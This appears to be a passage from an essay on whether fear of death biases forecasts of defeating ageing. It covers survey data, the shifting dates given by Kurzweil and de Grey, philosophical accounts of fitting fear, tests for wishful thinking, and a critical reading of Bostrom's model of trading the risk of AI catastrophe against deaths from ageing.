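| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,714 answered this question | Time in the field | Not significant |

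Most AI researchers are young. In 2016 the median career was six years long, so these surveys include few people near the end of their lives and could miss a modest effect. The surveys still make it unlikely that researchers in general base their predicted dates on when they expect to die.

Other differences were far larger. In 2016, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those whose first degree was from North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap is much larger than the difference in lifespan between the two regions.

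Zhang and colleagues asked the question again of people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076 in little more than three years. The change was not statistically significant, but there is no sign here that people hold on to a date near their own deaths. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, during a year in which AI improved a great deal and researchers' life expectancy hardly changed.

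AI Impacts suggests another test for wishful thinking, which is whether people who expect AI to be good for the world also expect it sooner. Zhang and colleagues checked this and found no significant relationship.

The surveys have an important gap because they concern human-level AI, which would not save anyone's life by itself. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for the Singularity or for uploading, which Maes had studied. Nobody seems to have repeated her comparison with a proper sample. A researcher could ask several hundred cryonics customers, aged 25 to 85, when they expect medicine to reach longevity escape velocity. If the 75-year-olds expected it several decades sooner than the 35-year-olds, despite having access to the same evidence, Maes would have been right about the people she had in mind.

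### Dates from Kurzweil and de Grey

A survey can't settle whether a particular person's forecasts follow the pattern. For about two decades, Kurzweil and de Grey have both been giving dates for the defeat of ageing.

In June 2008 John Tierney reported in The New York Times that, according to Kurzweil, anyone who could hang on for another 15 years would see their life expectancy rise faster than they aged. In 2016 Kurzweil told Playboy this would happen around 2029, and in 2024 he told The Guardian it would happen in the early 2030s. He has most recently settled on 2032. *Will aging end by 2032?* (The News International, 2026) describes an interview in which he gave that date, and *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) examines the forecast.

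De Grey wrote for BBC News in December 2004 that all the parts of his rejuvenation programme should work in mice within ten years and might take only another ten to work in people. In 2011 he told Reuters there was an even chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that there was an even chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036.

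| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date | Years away | His age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2008 | 2023 | 15 | 75 |
| Kurzweil | 2016 | About 2029 | 13 | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Early 2030s | 6 to 9 | 82 to 85 |
| Kurzweil | 2025 | About 2032 | 7 | 84 |
| Kurzweil | 2026 | 2032 | 6 | 84 |
| De Grey | 2004 | About 2024 | 20 | 61 |
| De Grey | 2011 | About 2036 (even chance) | 25 | 73 |
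| De Grey | 2021 | 2036 (even chance) | 15 | 73 |

Kurzweil pushed his predicted date back by nine years between 2008 and 2026, or about six months for every year that passed. Despite this substantial slip, the date was about nine years nearer in 2026 than it had been in 2008. De Grey pushed his date back by 12 years between 2004 and 2011, then kept it the same for a decade. His dates are only roughly comparable because he described slightly different achievements each time, and in 2004 he said only what might happen.

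A forecaster who learns something new ought to change the predicted date. An honest forecaster admits that the old date was wrong, explains what they have learned, and sometimes moves a date earlier as well as later. If the date only ever moves later, and the forecaster presents each new one with the same confidence as the last, readers have good reason to suspect that the date isn't based on the evidence.

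A forecaster can keep moving a predicted date back and still be reasoning soundly. Suppose a scientist thinks that defeating ageing depends on one lucky discovery, with a 3% chance of happening in any year. The discovery then has an even chance of coming within about 23 years. If ten years pass without it, it still has an even chance of coming within the next 23. De Grey could partly defend himself this way, since he gives probabilities. He has also long said that his dates depend on research funding, which is a real explanation for a delay but makes the forecast harder to refute.

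The same defence works less well for Kurzweil, who says that progress follows a predictable exponential curve. If the curve put longevity escape velocity in 2023 and medicine didn't reach it, either the curve was wrong or he misread it. The News International gives his reasons for choosing 2032, mainly the simulated trials he expects by 2030. It doesn't mention the 2023 date or what he learned from missing it.

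In Tierney's article, Kurzweil also made a forecast unrelated to survival. He said in 2008 that solar power would compete with fossil fuels on cost within five years, but it took closer to ten. As with self-driving cars, he was right about the direction but too early about the date, so general optimism may account for some of the slip in his longevity dates.

### How fast death rates would have to fall

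An adult's risk of dying in a given year roughly doubles with every eight years of age, or rises by about 9% a year. For the risk to stay level as a person grows older, medicine would have to reduce death rates at each age by about 8% every year. In recent decades, death rates at older ages in rich countries have typically fallen by between 1% and 2% a year. A fall of 1.5% offsets about a sixth of the yearly rise, or roughly two months of aging for each year lived.

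Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, to 79, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That is also about two months a year, half the four months Kurzweil claimed in 2024 and a sixth of the twelve months that longevity escape velocity requires.

In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), Jay Olshansky, who studies the limits of human lifespan, and three colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990, and concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing itself. A 2025 study of 23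 rich countries by José Andrade and colleagues forecast that no group born in a single year between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average.

In Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade*, Olshansky said that "a lot of good science" was going on in the field, but he wished people would stop promising everyone a life of 100, 120 or 150 years.

Advocates can answer that all of these figures come from a world without rejuvenation medicine. Olshansky and his colleagues allow an exception for treatments that slow ageing, and de Grey and Kurzweil are predicting such treatments. An essay for the Society of Actuaries makes a similar point about AI, warning that methods which extend past trends will become increasingly inadequate for forecasting death rates. Old records can't rule out a new kind of treatment, but they do show how sudden the break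 would have to be, since the yearly gain would need to grow about sixfold by 2032.

In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to take AI into account. The median expert expects life expectancy in the United States to reach 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The experts therefore think AI could make a large difference, but even the higher figure means life expectancy would rise by only about two and a half months a year. Kurzweil could object that he is talking about people who look after themselves diligently, while a national average includes people who cannot afford the newest treatments. But if diligent people stopped dying of old age in the 2030s, it is hard to believe that their treatments would stay rare enough for the next seventy years to keep the average down to 95.

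### The same man's forecast for AI

Kurzweil's other famous prediction, that human-level AI would arrive by 2029, has fared much better. He made it in 1999, according to Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a post by an admirer, and he has kept to that year ever since. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that an AI will then be able to "do everything that any human being can do".

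Kurzweil's date used to look extreme. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 gave such AI an even chance of arriving by about 2061, more than thirty years after his date. By the 2023 survey the gap had shrunk to 18 years. More recently, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among people who had taken part in a forecasting exercise for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts their number at 421, most of them fairly new to the field. If people predicted dates close to their own expected deaths, such a junior group should have given some of the latest dates. However, the organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, which probably attracted people who already expected rapid progress.

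Some experts still expect a longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from last spring, experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) estimated when a commercial AI system would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster chose 2047, though this was a demanding standard. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

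Kurzweil's forecast could still fail, since 2029 is more than two years away. One accurate date also wouldn't make him a reliable forecaster in general. He put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Still, his 1999 forecast was closer to what forecasters now expect than the forecasts most AI researchers made in 2016, when they had 17 more years of evidence.

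Kurzweil would turn 81 in 2029 and 84 in 2032, so both dates fall close to when a man of his generation might expect to die. Both also matter to his survival, because he expects AI to find the treatments that will keep him alive. In 1999 a critic could have dismissed the AI forecast by arguing that Kurzweil feared death and had chosen a date early enough to save himself. The critic might have been right about the fear but would still have rejected one of the better forecasts of its day. The longevity forecast is probably wrong, but the same argument is still a poor reason to reject it. Hofstadter had the opposite wish about AI and expected it to take centuries, a forecast that has fared far worse than Kurzweil's.

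The difference between the two forecasts probably comes from their subjects. Kurzweil based his AI date on the falling cost of computing, which engineers had measured for decades and which turned out to be a large part of what AI needed. Developers can also test a new model within days. A treatment for ageing, by contrast, has to work in a body that nobody fully understands, and testing whether it lengthens people's lives takes many years. Someone who knew nothing about Kurzweil's feelings could have trusted the AI forecast more for these reasons.

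A defender of the fear theory could reasonably reply that the same fear might have distorted one forecast and left the other almost untouched. Wishful thinking in the shock experiments grew stronger as the patterns became more ambiguous, and the evidence about ageing is more ambiguous than the evidence about computing. To test this, a researcher could score all of Kurzweil's dated predictions and compare those on which his life depends with equally uncertain ones on which it does not. If the first group were much too early and the second only slightly, that would be evidence that fear had affected his judgement. The forecasts for solar power and self-driving cars suggest that the second group would be early too, but two examples are not enough to say by how much.

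## How to tell a healthy fear of death from a distorting one

A person's fear of death and their estimate of their chance of escaping it need separate checks, because either can be reasonable when the other is not.

### When fear fits its object

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object merits it, so fear fits a charging bull and does not fit a moth. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, proposed three conditions for fitting fear in a 2012 New Scientist article adapted from his book *Death*:

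1. The thing a person fears is bad.
2. The chance of it happening is more than negligible. Tigers might tear you to pieces, but this is too unlikely to merit fear.
3. The person is uncertain whether it will happen, or how bad it will be.

The amount of fear should also be in proportion to the harm and the risk.

Kagan illustrates the uncertainty condition by imagining that you take a cookie to the office every day and somebody always steals it. You know that tomorrow's cookie will disappear, and you know exactly what you will lose, so fear makes no sense. If the thief struck at random, you might reasonably be a little afraid.

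Kagan accepts the deprivation account but concludes that much of the ordinary fear of death is misplaced. Everyone knows they will die, and only the timing is uncertain. He compares this to a teenager at a party waiting for a mother's call to come home. The teenager has nothing to fear if she always calls at midnight, but can reasonably fear an early call if she might ring at any time between eleven and one. Even so, Kagan thinks terror is out of place in a healthy person, and points out that an 80-year-old has a better than 90% chance of living another year.

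The prospect of defeating ageing makes the time of death much more uncertain. A man who is sure that old age will kill him at about 85 may be wrong by a decade or two. If he thinks medicine might defeat ageing, he no longer knows whether he will die of old age at all, and his death could be ten years away or several hundred. He also stands to lose far more by dying early, like a teenager called home from a party after hearing a rumour that anyone still there at one o'clock could stay all summer.

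The prospect of a much longer life can make a stronger fear of death proportionate, even for people who think that prospect unlikely. Suppose a woman of 60 expects 25 more years of life and gives herself a 5% chance of receiving a treatment that would add 500. That chance adds an average of 25 years (0.05 × 500), so by her own estimate she would lose twice as much by dying tomorrow as a sceptic of the same age. The calculation treats a year in the distant future as equal in value to next year, which Bernard Williams would have disputed, and the 500 is a guess. It also suggests how fear could reinforce itself. If fear raised her estimate from 5% to 20%, she would seem to have 125 years to lose, and even greater fear would seem proportionate.

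Under Kagan's conditions, rejuvenation research makes it more reasonable to fear dying too soon, but no more reasonable to fear dying eventually, because people who did not age would still die.

Cochrane, in *Fear of Death and the Will to Live*, rejects the requirement that a feared harm be uncertain, since he would feel fear even if he knew that a car was about to hit him. Kagan could answer that Cochrane would not know how badly the car would injure him. But a prisoner may know the exact hour and method of his execution, and few people would tell him that his fear made no sense. On the account of fear that Blatter (2025) examines in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, fear is a fitting response to danger, meaning a probability of harm to something of value. A certain harm still counts as a danger on this account because its probability is 100%. The cookie may be a misleading example, since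 losing one hardly merits fear even when the thief strikes at random.

Another objection concerns the requirement that the feared thing be bad. The philosopher Kai Draper argues that death is not bad in the way that merits fear. As Beglin explains in *Fearing Death as Fearing the Loss of One's Life*, Draper distinguishes things that are bad in themselves, such as pain, from things that are merely worse than an alternative. It is reasonable to fear a snarling dog because its bite would hurt, but not because the medical bills would leave too little money for a fine wine. Draper places death in the second category because it merely deprives people of good things.

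Beglin replies with the case of Loiselle, an imaginary woman in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. She dreads losing the ability to make decisions, to act on what she cares about and to be the person she has always thought she was. This loss is bad only compared with keeping those abilities, yet hardly anyone would call her irrational. Death would take away the same abilities. Beglin seems to be right, though someone could object that Loiselle really fears the confusion and distress, which are bad in themselves. A promise that her dementia would be pleasant would probably not reassure her much.

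### Fear that damages a life

A fitting emotion can still be bad for the person who has it. *Why Lament a Bad Death?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of someone robbed of everything they own. Lamenting the loss would be appropriate, but it might only make the victim unhappier.

Clinicians look mainly at how a fear affects someone's life. Psychology Tools' *Learn About Death Anxiety* describes fear of death as normal, but estimates that up to 10% of people have death anxiety and about 3% fear death intensely. *Reliability and validity of the death anxiety scale* cites evidence linking such fear to compulsive washing, avoiding other people and constantly checking one's body for symptoms. Someone who checks his pulse forty times a day and can no longer work needs treatment, while someone who thinks about death most evenings and then falls asleep probably doesn't.

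A high questionnaire score alone does not show that a fear is excessive. *Effects of different psychosocial interventions on death anxiety in patients* mentions an Iranian study in which more than 90% of people with heart failure had moderate to severe death anxiety, and describes such anxiety as a natural response to illness. These patients were in real danger. A low score may also be misleading because, as The Open University notes, people may be reluctant to admit their fear.

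Death anxiety often accompanies other psychological problems. *The relationship between death anxiety and self-esteem* reports a meta-analysis of 99 studies that found a correlation of 0.58 between death anxiety and symptoms of poor mental health in clinical samples, and 0.33 in other people. In the second group, differences in death anxiety account for only about 11% of the variation in symptoms. The studies measured both at the same time, so they can't show which causes the other.

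None of this research measures whether frightened people hold accurate beliefs. Someone terrified of death may still carefully estimate the chance of cryonic revival at 3%, and someone else may feel calm because they are wrongly certain of being revived.

Cochrane's account of panic may explain why she felt so calm. He writes that people facing a threat judge whether they can cope with it. Their fear eases if they see a way to cope, and can turn into panic if they don't. Nobody can cope with being dead, but someone who believes in cryonics sees something they can do. A possible escape makes fear more appropriate on Kagan's conditions, but on Cochrane's account it makes people less afraid. Someone whose calm depends on a possible escape has a strong motive to keep believing in it.

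Arguments may do little to calm such a fear. New Philosopher describes the philosopher Herbert Fingarette, who had argued in a book that fearing one's own death was irrational. At 97 he was frightened of dying and could not reason himself out of it. He decided that he had been wrong, but his fear doesn't show that he was, just as an advocate's fear of death doesn't show that life extension will fail.

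Some advocates disagree about whether to keep the fear. An essay published by IEET, a transhumanist organisation, urges readers to embrace it and let it motivate them "without completely taking over". *My attitude towards death* favours replacing it. Its writer suspects that part of him wants to stay afraid so that he remains ambitious, and he tries to reassure that part by pointing to his excitement about a very long life and his wish to make the future go well. His approach seems safer for forecasters, though excitement can also make people too hopeful.

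### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause is unconnected with its truth. In a 2011 paper on evolutionary debunking arguments, the philosopher Guy Kahane identified two premises that they share: one about what caused the belief, and one about whether such a cause tracks the truth. Against a man who is confident that cryonics will work, a full version would run:

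1. Fear of death caused his belief that doctors will one day revive him.
2. Fear of death does not track whether they will, since he would be just as afraid if revival were impossible.
3. He has no independent evidence that sustains the belief.
4. Therefore his belief deserves less trust than he gives it.

The claim that fear caused someone's belief in cryonics could mean that fear got them interested in it or that fear keeps them convinced now. A girl might learn Pythagoras's theorem because she has a crush on her teacher, but if she believes it years later because she can prove it, the crush is no reason to doubt her. Biographies and experiments that remind people of death mostly concern how people become interested in an idea or come to support it, so a critic who cites them still has to show that fear keeps the believer convinced.

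Therapy could provide a better test. According to Psychology Tools, cognitive behavioural therapy is an effective treatment for death anxiety. A researcher could recruit anxious cryonics customers, give half the therapy at once and put the others on a waiting list. Both groups would estimate the chance of revival before and after the treatment period. If the treated customers became less afraid and lowered their estimates more than the others, fear had probably been raising their estimates, because they would have learned nothing in therapy about preserving brains.

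Fear alone is not a reliable guide to what is true. People in 1400 dreaded death too, and no one could have preserved them. But fear can lead people to check the evidence, as when a nervous passenger looks up accident statistics and rightly concludes that flying is very safe.

The argument depends most on the premise that he has no evidence acceptable to people without his fear, but some exists. The physicians in McKenzie's survey had no obvious personal stake in cryonics, and their median estimate of 25.5% for preservation could support a modest hope of revival, though not near certainty.

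In a 2018 paper on irrelevant influences, the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. On her view, learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief isn't always such a reason. This seems right, because nearly everyone's beliefs depend partly on where they grew up, and few of us could keep any opinions if that were enough to discredit them. The experiments with threatened shocks give some reason to expect frightened people to make errors, but they don't show how large the error would be in a forecast about cryonics.

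Even if all the premises are true, they do not show that revival will fail. Suppose you think it is three o'clock because of a clock on the wall, and then learn that the clock has stopped. It could still be three o'clock, so you should go back to whatever you would have guessed without the clock. If the man puts the chance of revival at 90% and the independent evidence supports 5%, a successful debunking argument should bring him down to 5%, not to zero.

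### Freud's illusions and Lewis's Bulver

Sigmund Freud made the best-known argument of this kind about religion in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927). He called a belief an illusion when a wish plays a prominent part in motivating it. An illusion in this sense need not be false. For example, a poor girl may believe that a prince will marry her, and Freud notes that this has occasionally happened. He also classed Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to India as an illusion, but considered Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung an error.

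Freud thought the alchemists' dream of turning other metals into gold might be an illusion that would come true. Physicists have since done it, in minute amounts and at a cost far above the gold's value. The alchemists' own methods could never have worked, so their dream came true even though they had no good reason to believe it would.

Freud found it very odd that religion describes the world exactly as people would wish it to be. Such a match is less suspicious in a technology, because engineers try to build what people want. People had wanted painless surgery for thousands of years before anaesthetics, and that wish helped produce them by giving chemists and dentists a reason to experiment.

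He also rejected defending a comforting belief on the grounds that nobody can disprove it, because "no right to believe anything is derived from" ignorance. The lack of proof that reviving a frozen person is impossible doesn't justify putting the chance at 90%.

C. S. Lewis thought that people used such psychological explanations far too freely. In a 1941 essay, he invented Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never has to refute an opponent, because he can assume the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis called this vice Bulverism. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) describes it as skipping the key steps of an argument, and a reader's comment there quotes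 Lewis's remark that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes.

Lewis's example is a man who believes he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to check his figures. His psychology is relevant only if he has added them up wrong, in which case you can ask whether a wish explains the mistake.

### Mitteldorf's admission

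In *Love of Life? or Fear of Death?*, Josh Mitteldorf, who blogs about ageing research, admits to the motive that critics suspect, saying that a large part of his interest in the subject "derives from fear of death". As a small boy he was terrified by the thought of an eternity of nothingness, and in bed he would do maths problems from his father to keep the thought away. He now thinks that pursuing longevity also diverts him from the fear, since he would still die eventually even if ageing were cured.

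Lewis would advise us to check Mitteldorf's arithmetic first. Mitteldorf correctly calculates that if medicine cured ageing and left a one in a thousand chance of dying each year, people would live for 1,000 years on average. But he gives himself a 1 in 4 chance of reaching 2,000, when the true figure is about 1 in 7. He seems to have assumed that half of all people would reach the average age, but only about 37% would. The mistake makes a very long life look more likely than it is, as one might expect from wishful thinking. But someone with no fear of death could easily make it too, and Mitteldorf's argument doesn't depend on it.

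We learn more from how he handles evidence. He describes reports of near-death experiences, past lives and telepathy as scientifically credible evidence that consciousness extends beyond the brain, which is much too generous. Yet he adds that relying on them feels like "a grasping for loopholes", and doesn't treat them as a cure for his fear. In another post he removed the herb ginkgo from a list of promising supplements because he couldn't find convincing evidence for it. He had also taken the supplement SAMe for most of ten years, although he could find no study of its effect on rodent lifespan. When he began taking deprenyl, a drug that affects mood and has lengthened the lives of rodents and dogs, he worried that it might impair his judgement and asked friends to tell him if they noticed a change.

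His record is mixed, but several times he resisted what he wanted to believe despite his fear, and someone who knew only about the fear would have missed this.

### When the speaker's motive matters

Lewis's advice works only for people who can check the figures. Few cryonics customers can judge how well a preservative protects brain tissue, so most have to rely on someone else's judgement, and that person's motives affect how far their opinion can be trusted.

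Suppose you think a new treatment has a 10% chance of working, and you can ask one of two advisers about it. The neutral adviser has a 90% chance of calling a treatment promising if it will work, and a 30% chance if it won't. For the hopeful adviser, who badly wants a cure, the chances are 99% and 80%. The table shows how likely you should think the treatment is to work after hearing each adviser's opinion.

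| Adviser | Chance after "promising" | Chance after "unpromising" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25% | 1.6% |
| Hopeful | 12% | 0.6% |

A hopeful adviser would probably encourage you anyway, so their encouragement is very weak evidence. But if they discourage you, that is stronger evidence than the same advice from someone neutral. If a lifelong advocate of cryonics concludes that a preservation method has failed, a listener who can't follow the chemistry should take this very seriously.

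Money, pride and loyalty to friends can bias an adviser just as fear can. Fear is harder to observe than a shareholding, so a listener will usually learn more from an adviser's past forecasts than from guessing at their feelings. If the adviser publishes an argument that the listener can check, the motive becomes irrelevant.

### Five practical tests

Some signs of distorted judgement are visible in what people say and do:

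1. Does the person's estimate move when the evidence changes, whether the news is good or bad?
2. Do they judge how likely the outcome is separately from how much they want it?
3. Would evidence of the same quality persuade them of something they did not want to believe?
4. When a predicted date passes, do they explain what went wrong and correct their other forecasts to match?
5. Do they hedge, by preparing for the possibility that they are wrong?

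Someone can fail these tests for reasons other than fear, such as vanity or carelessness, so a failure is evidence of poor judgement but doesn't show what caused it. People can try the tests on themselves, but Kunda's work suggests that they are good at finding justifications for what they want to believe. It helps to write down in advance what would change one's mind and to give a copy to a friend who disagrees.

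### Two cryonics customers

Imagine two customers of the same cryonics provider. Ruth gives revival a 5% chance, and Daniel gives it 90%.

Daniel's figure is harder to defend because revival requires good preservation, safe storage, a method of revival and someone who chooses to use it on him. If these four conditions are equally likely and independent, each needs a chance of about 97% to give 90% overall. Ruth needs only about 47% for each. The conditions may not be independent, since a society rich enough to invent revival might also be good at looking after its frozen dead. But the overall chance can never be higher than that of the least likely condition. If Daniel accepted the physicians' 25.5% for preservation, he could not give revival more than 25.5%, so he has to explain why he knows better than they do.

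Ruth's estimate may also be somewhat hopeful. If she accepts the 25.5%, each of the other three conditions needs a chance of about 58%.

Suppose that researchers thaw an animal brain preserved by the provider's method and find the connections between its cells badly damaged. Ruth and Daniel agree that this result is four times as likely if revival will never work as if it will. Ruth should then lower her estimate from 5% to about 1.3%, and Daniel his from 90% to about 69%. If he still says 90%, he is ignoring evidence whose importance he has just accepted. If the brain had instead been in excellent condition, and they had agreed that this result was four times as likely if revival will work, Ruth should have raised her estimate to about 17%. If she stays at 5% whatever the result, she fails the test too.

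A friend could test whether Daniel separates probability from desire by asking him how likely revival is for a former business partner he detests, who was preserved by the same provider using the same method. If Daniel gives himself a 90% chance and the partner 40%, he should be able to name a relevant difference, such as a long delay before the partner's body was cooled. If he can't, his desires have probably affected his estimate.

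The provider might also publish a study of six rabbits that suggests its method preserves memories. Daniel finds it convincing. His friend asks whether he would have been equally convinced by a study with the same design that suggested the method destroys memories. If Daniel would have objected that six rabbits are far too few, he should make the same objection to the provider's study.

Suppose he also predicted in 2010 that scientists would revive a frozen dog by 2025. A good explanation for the missed date would be that cooling a large body evenly was much harder than he had thought. He should then be less confident about human bodies too, since they are larger than most dogs. If he moves the date to 2035 and keeps his 90%, as Kurzweil moved his date for longevity escape velocity without losing confidence, he has not learned from the mistake.

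Ruth has made a will, saves for her old age and has told her brother what she would want him to know if she never came back. Daniel has done none of this. Even if his 90% is right, he has a one in ten chance of being dead for good, and making a will takes little effort, so his behaviour suggests that he is either careless or more certain than he admits. If he had quietly made all these arrangements, the 90% might be something he says out of hope, and he might give a lower figure if someone asked him to bet on it.

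So far Ruth looks more sensible, but a low estimate can still reflect poor judgement. If a fair reading of the evidence supported only 0.1%, her 5% would be fifty times too high, and she might have chosen it because it sounds modest and still leaves room for hope. Daniel might be a specialist who can defend his figure for each condition and lowers it after bad news. He would probably still be wrong, but there would be less reason to blame fear. Ruth may also be the more frightened of the two, because Daniel is 90% sure of waking up and so has less to fear.

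### The same tests for critics

Critics who want the technology to fail should face the same questions. Suppose a historian called Helen believes that much longer lives would entrench the power of the rich, and says that no treatment will ever slow human ageing. Her objection to longer lives may be correct, but it has no bearing on whether such a treatment is possible. She could check whether it has affected her prediction by imagining that every government had agreed to provide the treatment free. If she then thinks scientists are more likely to be able to develop it, her dislike of the consequences has probably been lowering her estimate.

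A friend could ask her what result from the glaucoma trial, or from a study of ageing dogs, would change her mind. If she says nothing would, she is no more open to evidence than Daniel. She may point out that many drugs work in mice and then fail in people, which is a good reason for doubt. But she should apply the same reasoning to a new malaria drug that she hopes will succeed.

Critics can also prepare for outcomes they consider unlikely. If Helen thinks there is even a 2% chance that lifespans will rise greatly by 2060, she might support some planning for the effects on pensions and inheritance. That planning would cost little and would help prevent the unequal world she fears.

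Helen is less likely to be embarrassed by a missed date, because someone who says "never" doesn't give one. Hofstadter, who wanted AI to remain far off, expected it to take hundreds of years, so he could later see how wrong his estimate was. Helen could make a similar commitment by predicting that no drug will lengthen the lives of healthy middle-aged dogs by 15% in a large trial before 2035. If one did, she would need to explain her mistake and say how much the result had raised her estimate for people.

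## Deaths from ageing as a reason to build superintelligence soon

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases of old age, and some advocates of rapid AI development argue that superintelligent AI is the best hope for people alive now. Such an AI might also kill everyone. Someone who is too hopeful about rejuvenation would accept too much of that risk, and the mistake could kill other people too. By comparison, a cryonics customer who overestimates his chance of revival mostly wastes his own money.

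Nick Bostrom, who wrote the fable of the dragon, has worked out this trade-off in detail, and his answer depends on whose interests he counts.

### Possible people and existing people

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) argued that delay in settling our part of the universe wastes stellar energy that could support people. By his most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. This is a reason to develop technology quickly, but he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more, and that cutting it by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if people could use the stars for a little over one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose about 1% of that future, as would a one-point rise in the risk of losing all of it.

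This reasoning gives weight to people who will exist only if humanity survives. At the end of the same paper, Bostrom considered a person-affecting view, which gives weight only to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive will see the stars settled, extinction would shorten each person's life by about 40 years, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some of them will live that long below 1%, because technological forecasts are so unreliable. With so much to gain, he argued, people who hold this view should emphasise speed and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction.

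*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops the person-affecting half of the argument and leaves the other half for later work. Bostrom had already made the case for speed in the first paper, which appeared when he was 30, so growing older can't have given him the idea. But a critic might point out that he is now 53 and has more to gain from haste, and this could have influenced which half he chose to develop.

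### From 40 years to 1,400

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass. The patient might die during surgery, but without it he can expect to live only a few more months.

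In the simplest version of his model, people now alive have 40 more years on average if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does and it goes well, medicine lowers everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%, and keeps it there. A constant risk of 0.07% a year gives a life expectancy of about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching now, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy if

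*(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40*

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be *(1 − x) · 60 > 40*, and *x* would have to be below 33%. Even if life became twice as good without becoming longer, Bostrom's general formula would allow a risk of up to 50%.

The 97% is an average, so it can hide large differences between people's outcomes. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Few people would compare a heart operation to a launch that killed 97% of the population and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, but that launch would pass the test because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42.

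The formula also includes no failure other than death. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, so the acceptable chance of building such a machine could be higher than 97%. But survivors might live under the permanent control of whoever owned the machine, or in conditions worse than death. Counting those outcomes would lower the acceptable risk.

Discounting makes a larger difference. Many people care less about the distant future than about next year, and Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as this year. In the simple model, that rate shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Making the promised life endless would raise it only to about 45%.

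He also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many, which makes them more cautious too. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even with $10,000 added.

### How long to wait

Developers could delay superintelligence rather than build it now or never, which would give safety researchers time to reduce the risk. Bostrom therefore asks how long a delay would be worth the deaths during it.

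In his model, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before launch. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth every year, the first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points, which is well worth the deaths. At a risk of 10%, the same research would lower it by only one point in a year, and waiting would cost more than it saved. The best waiting time in years is

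*t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table shows some results.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
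|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits before building superintelligence come when safety progress is moderate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Discounting at 3% lengthens the waits, for example from eight months to about two and a half years.

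The 2.5% overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It comes from giving everyone the same constant risk of death, whereas most deaths happen in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. If we raise the yearly rate to 0.9% because the present population would age during the delay, the wait of eight months becomes nearly ten years. On Bostrom's moral assumptions, the case for haste is therefore much weaker than it appears in the table.

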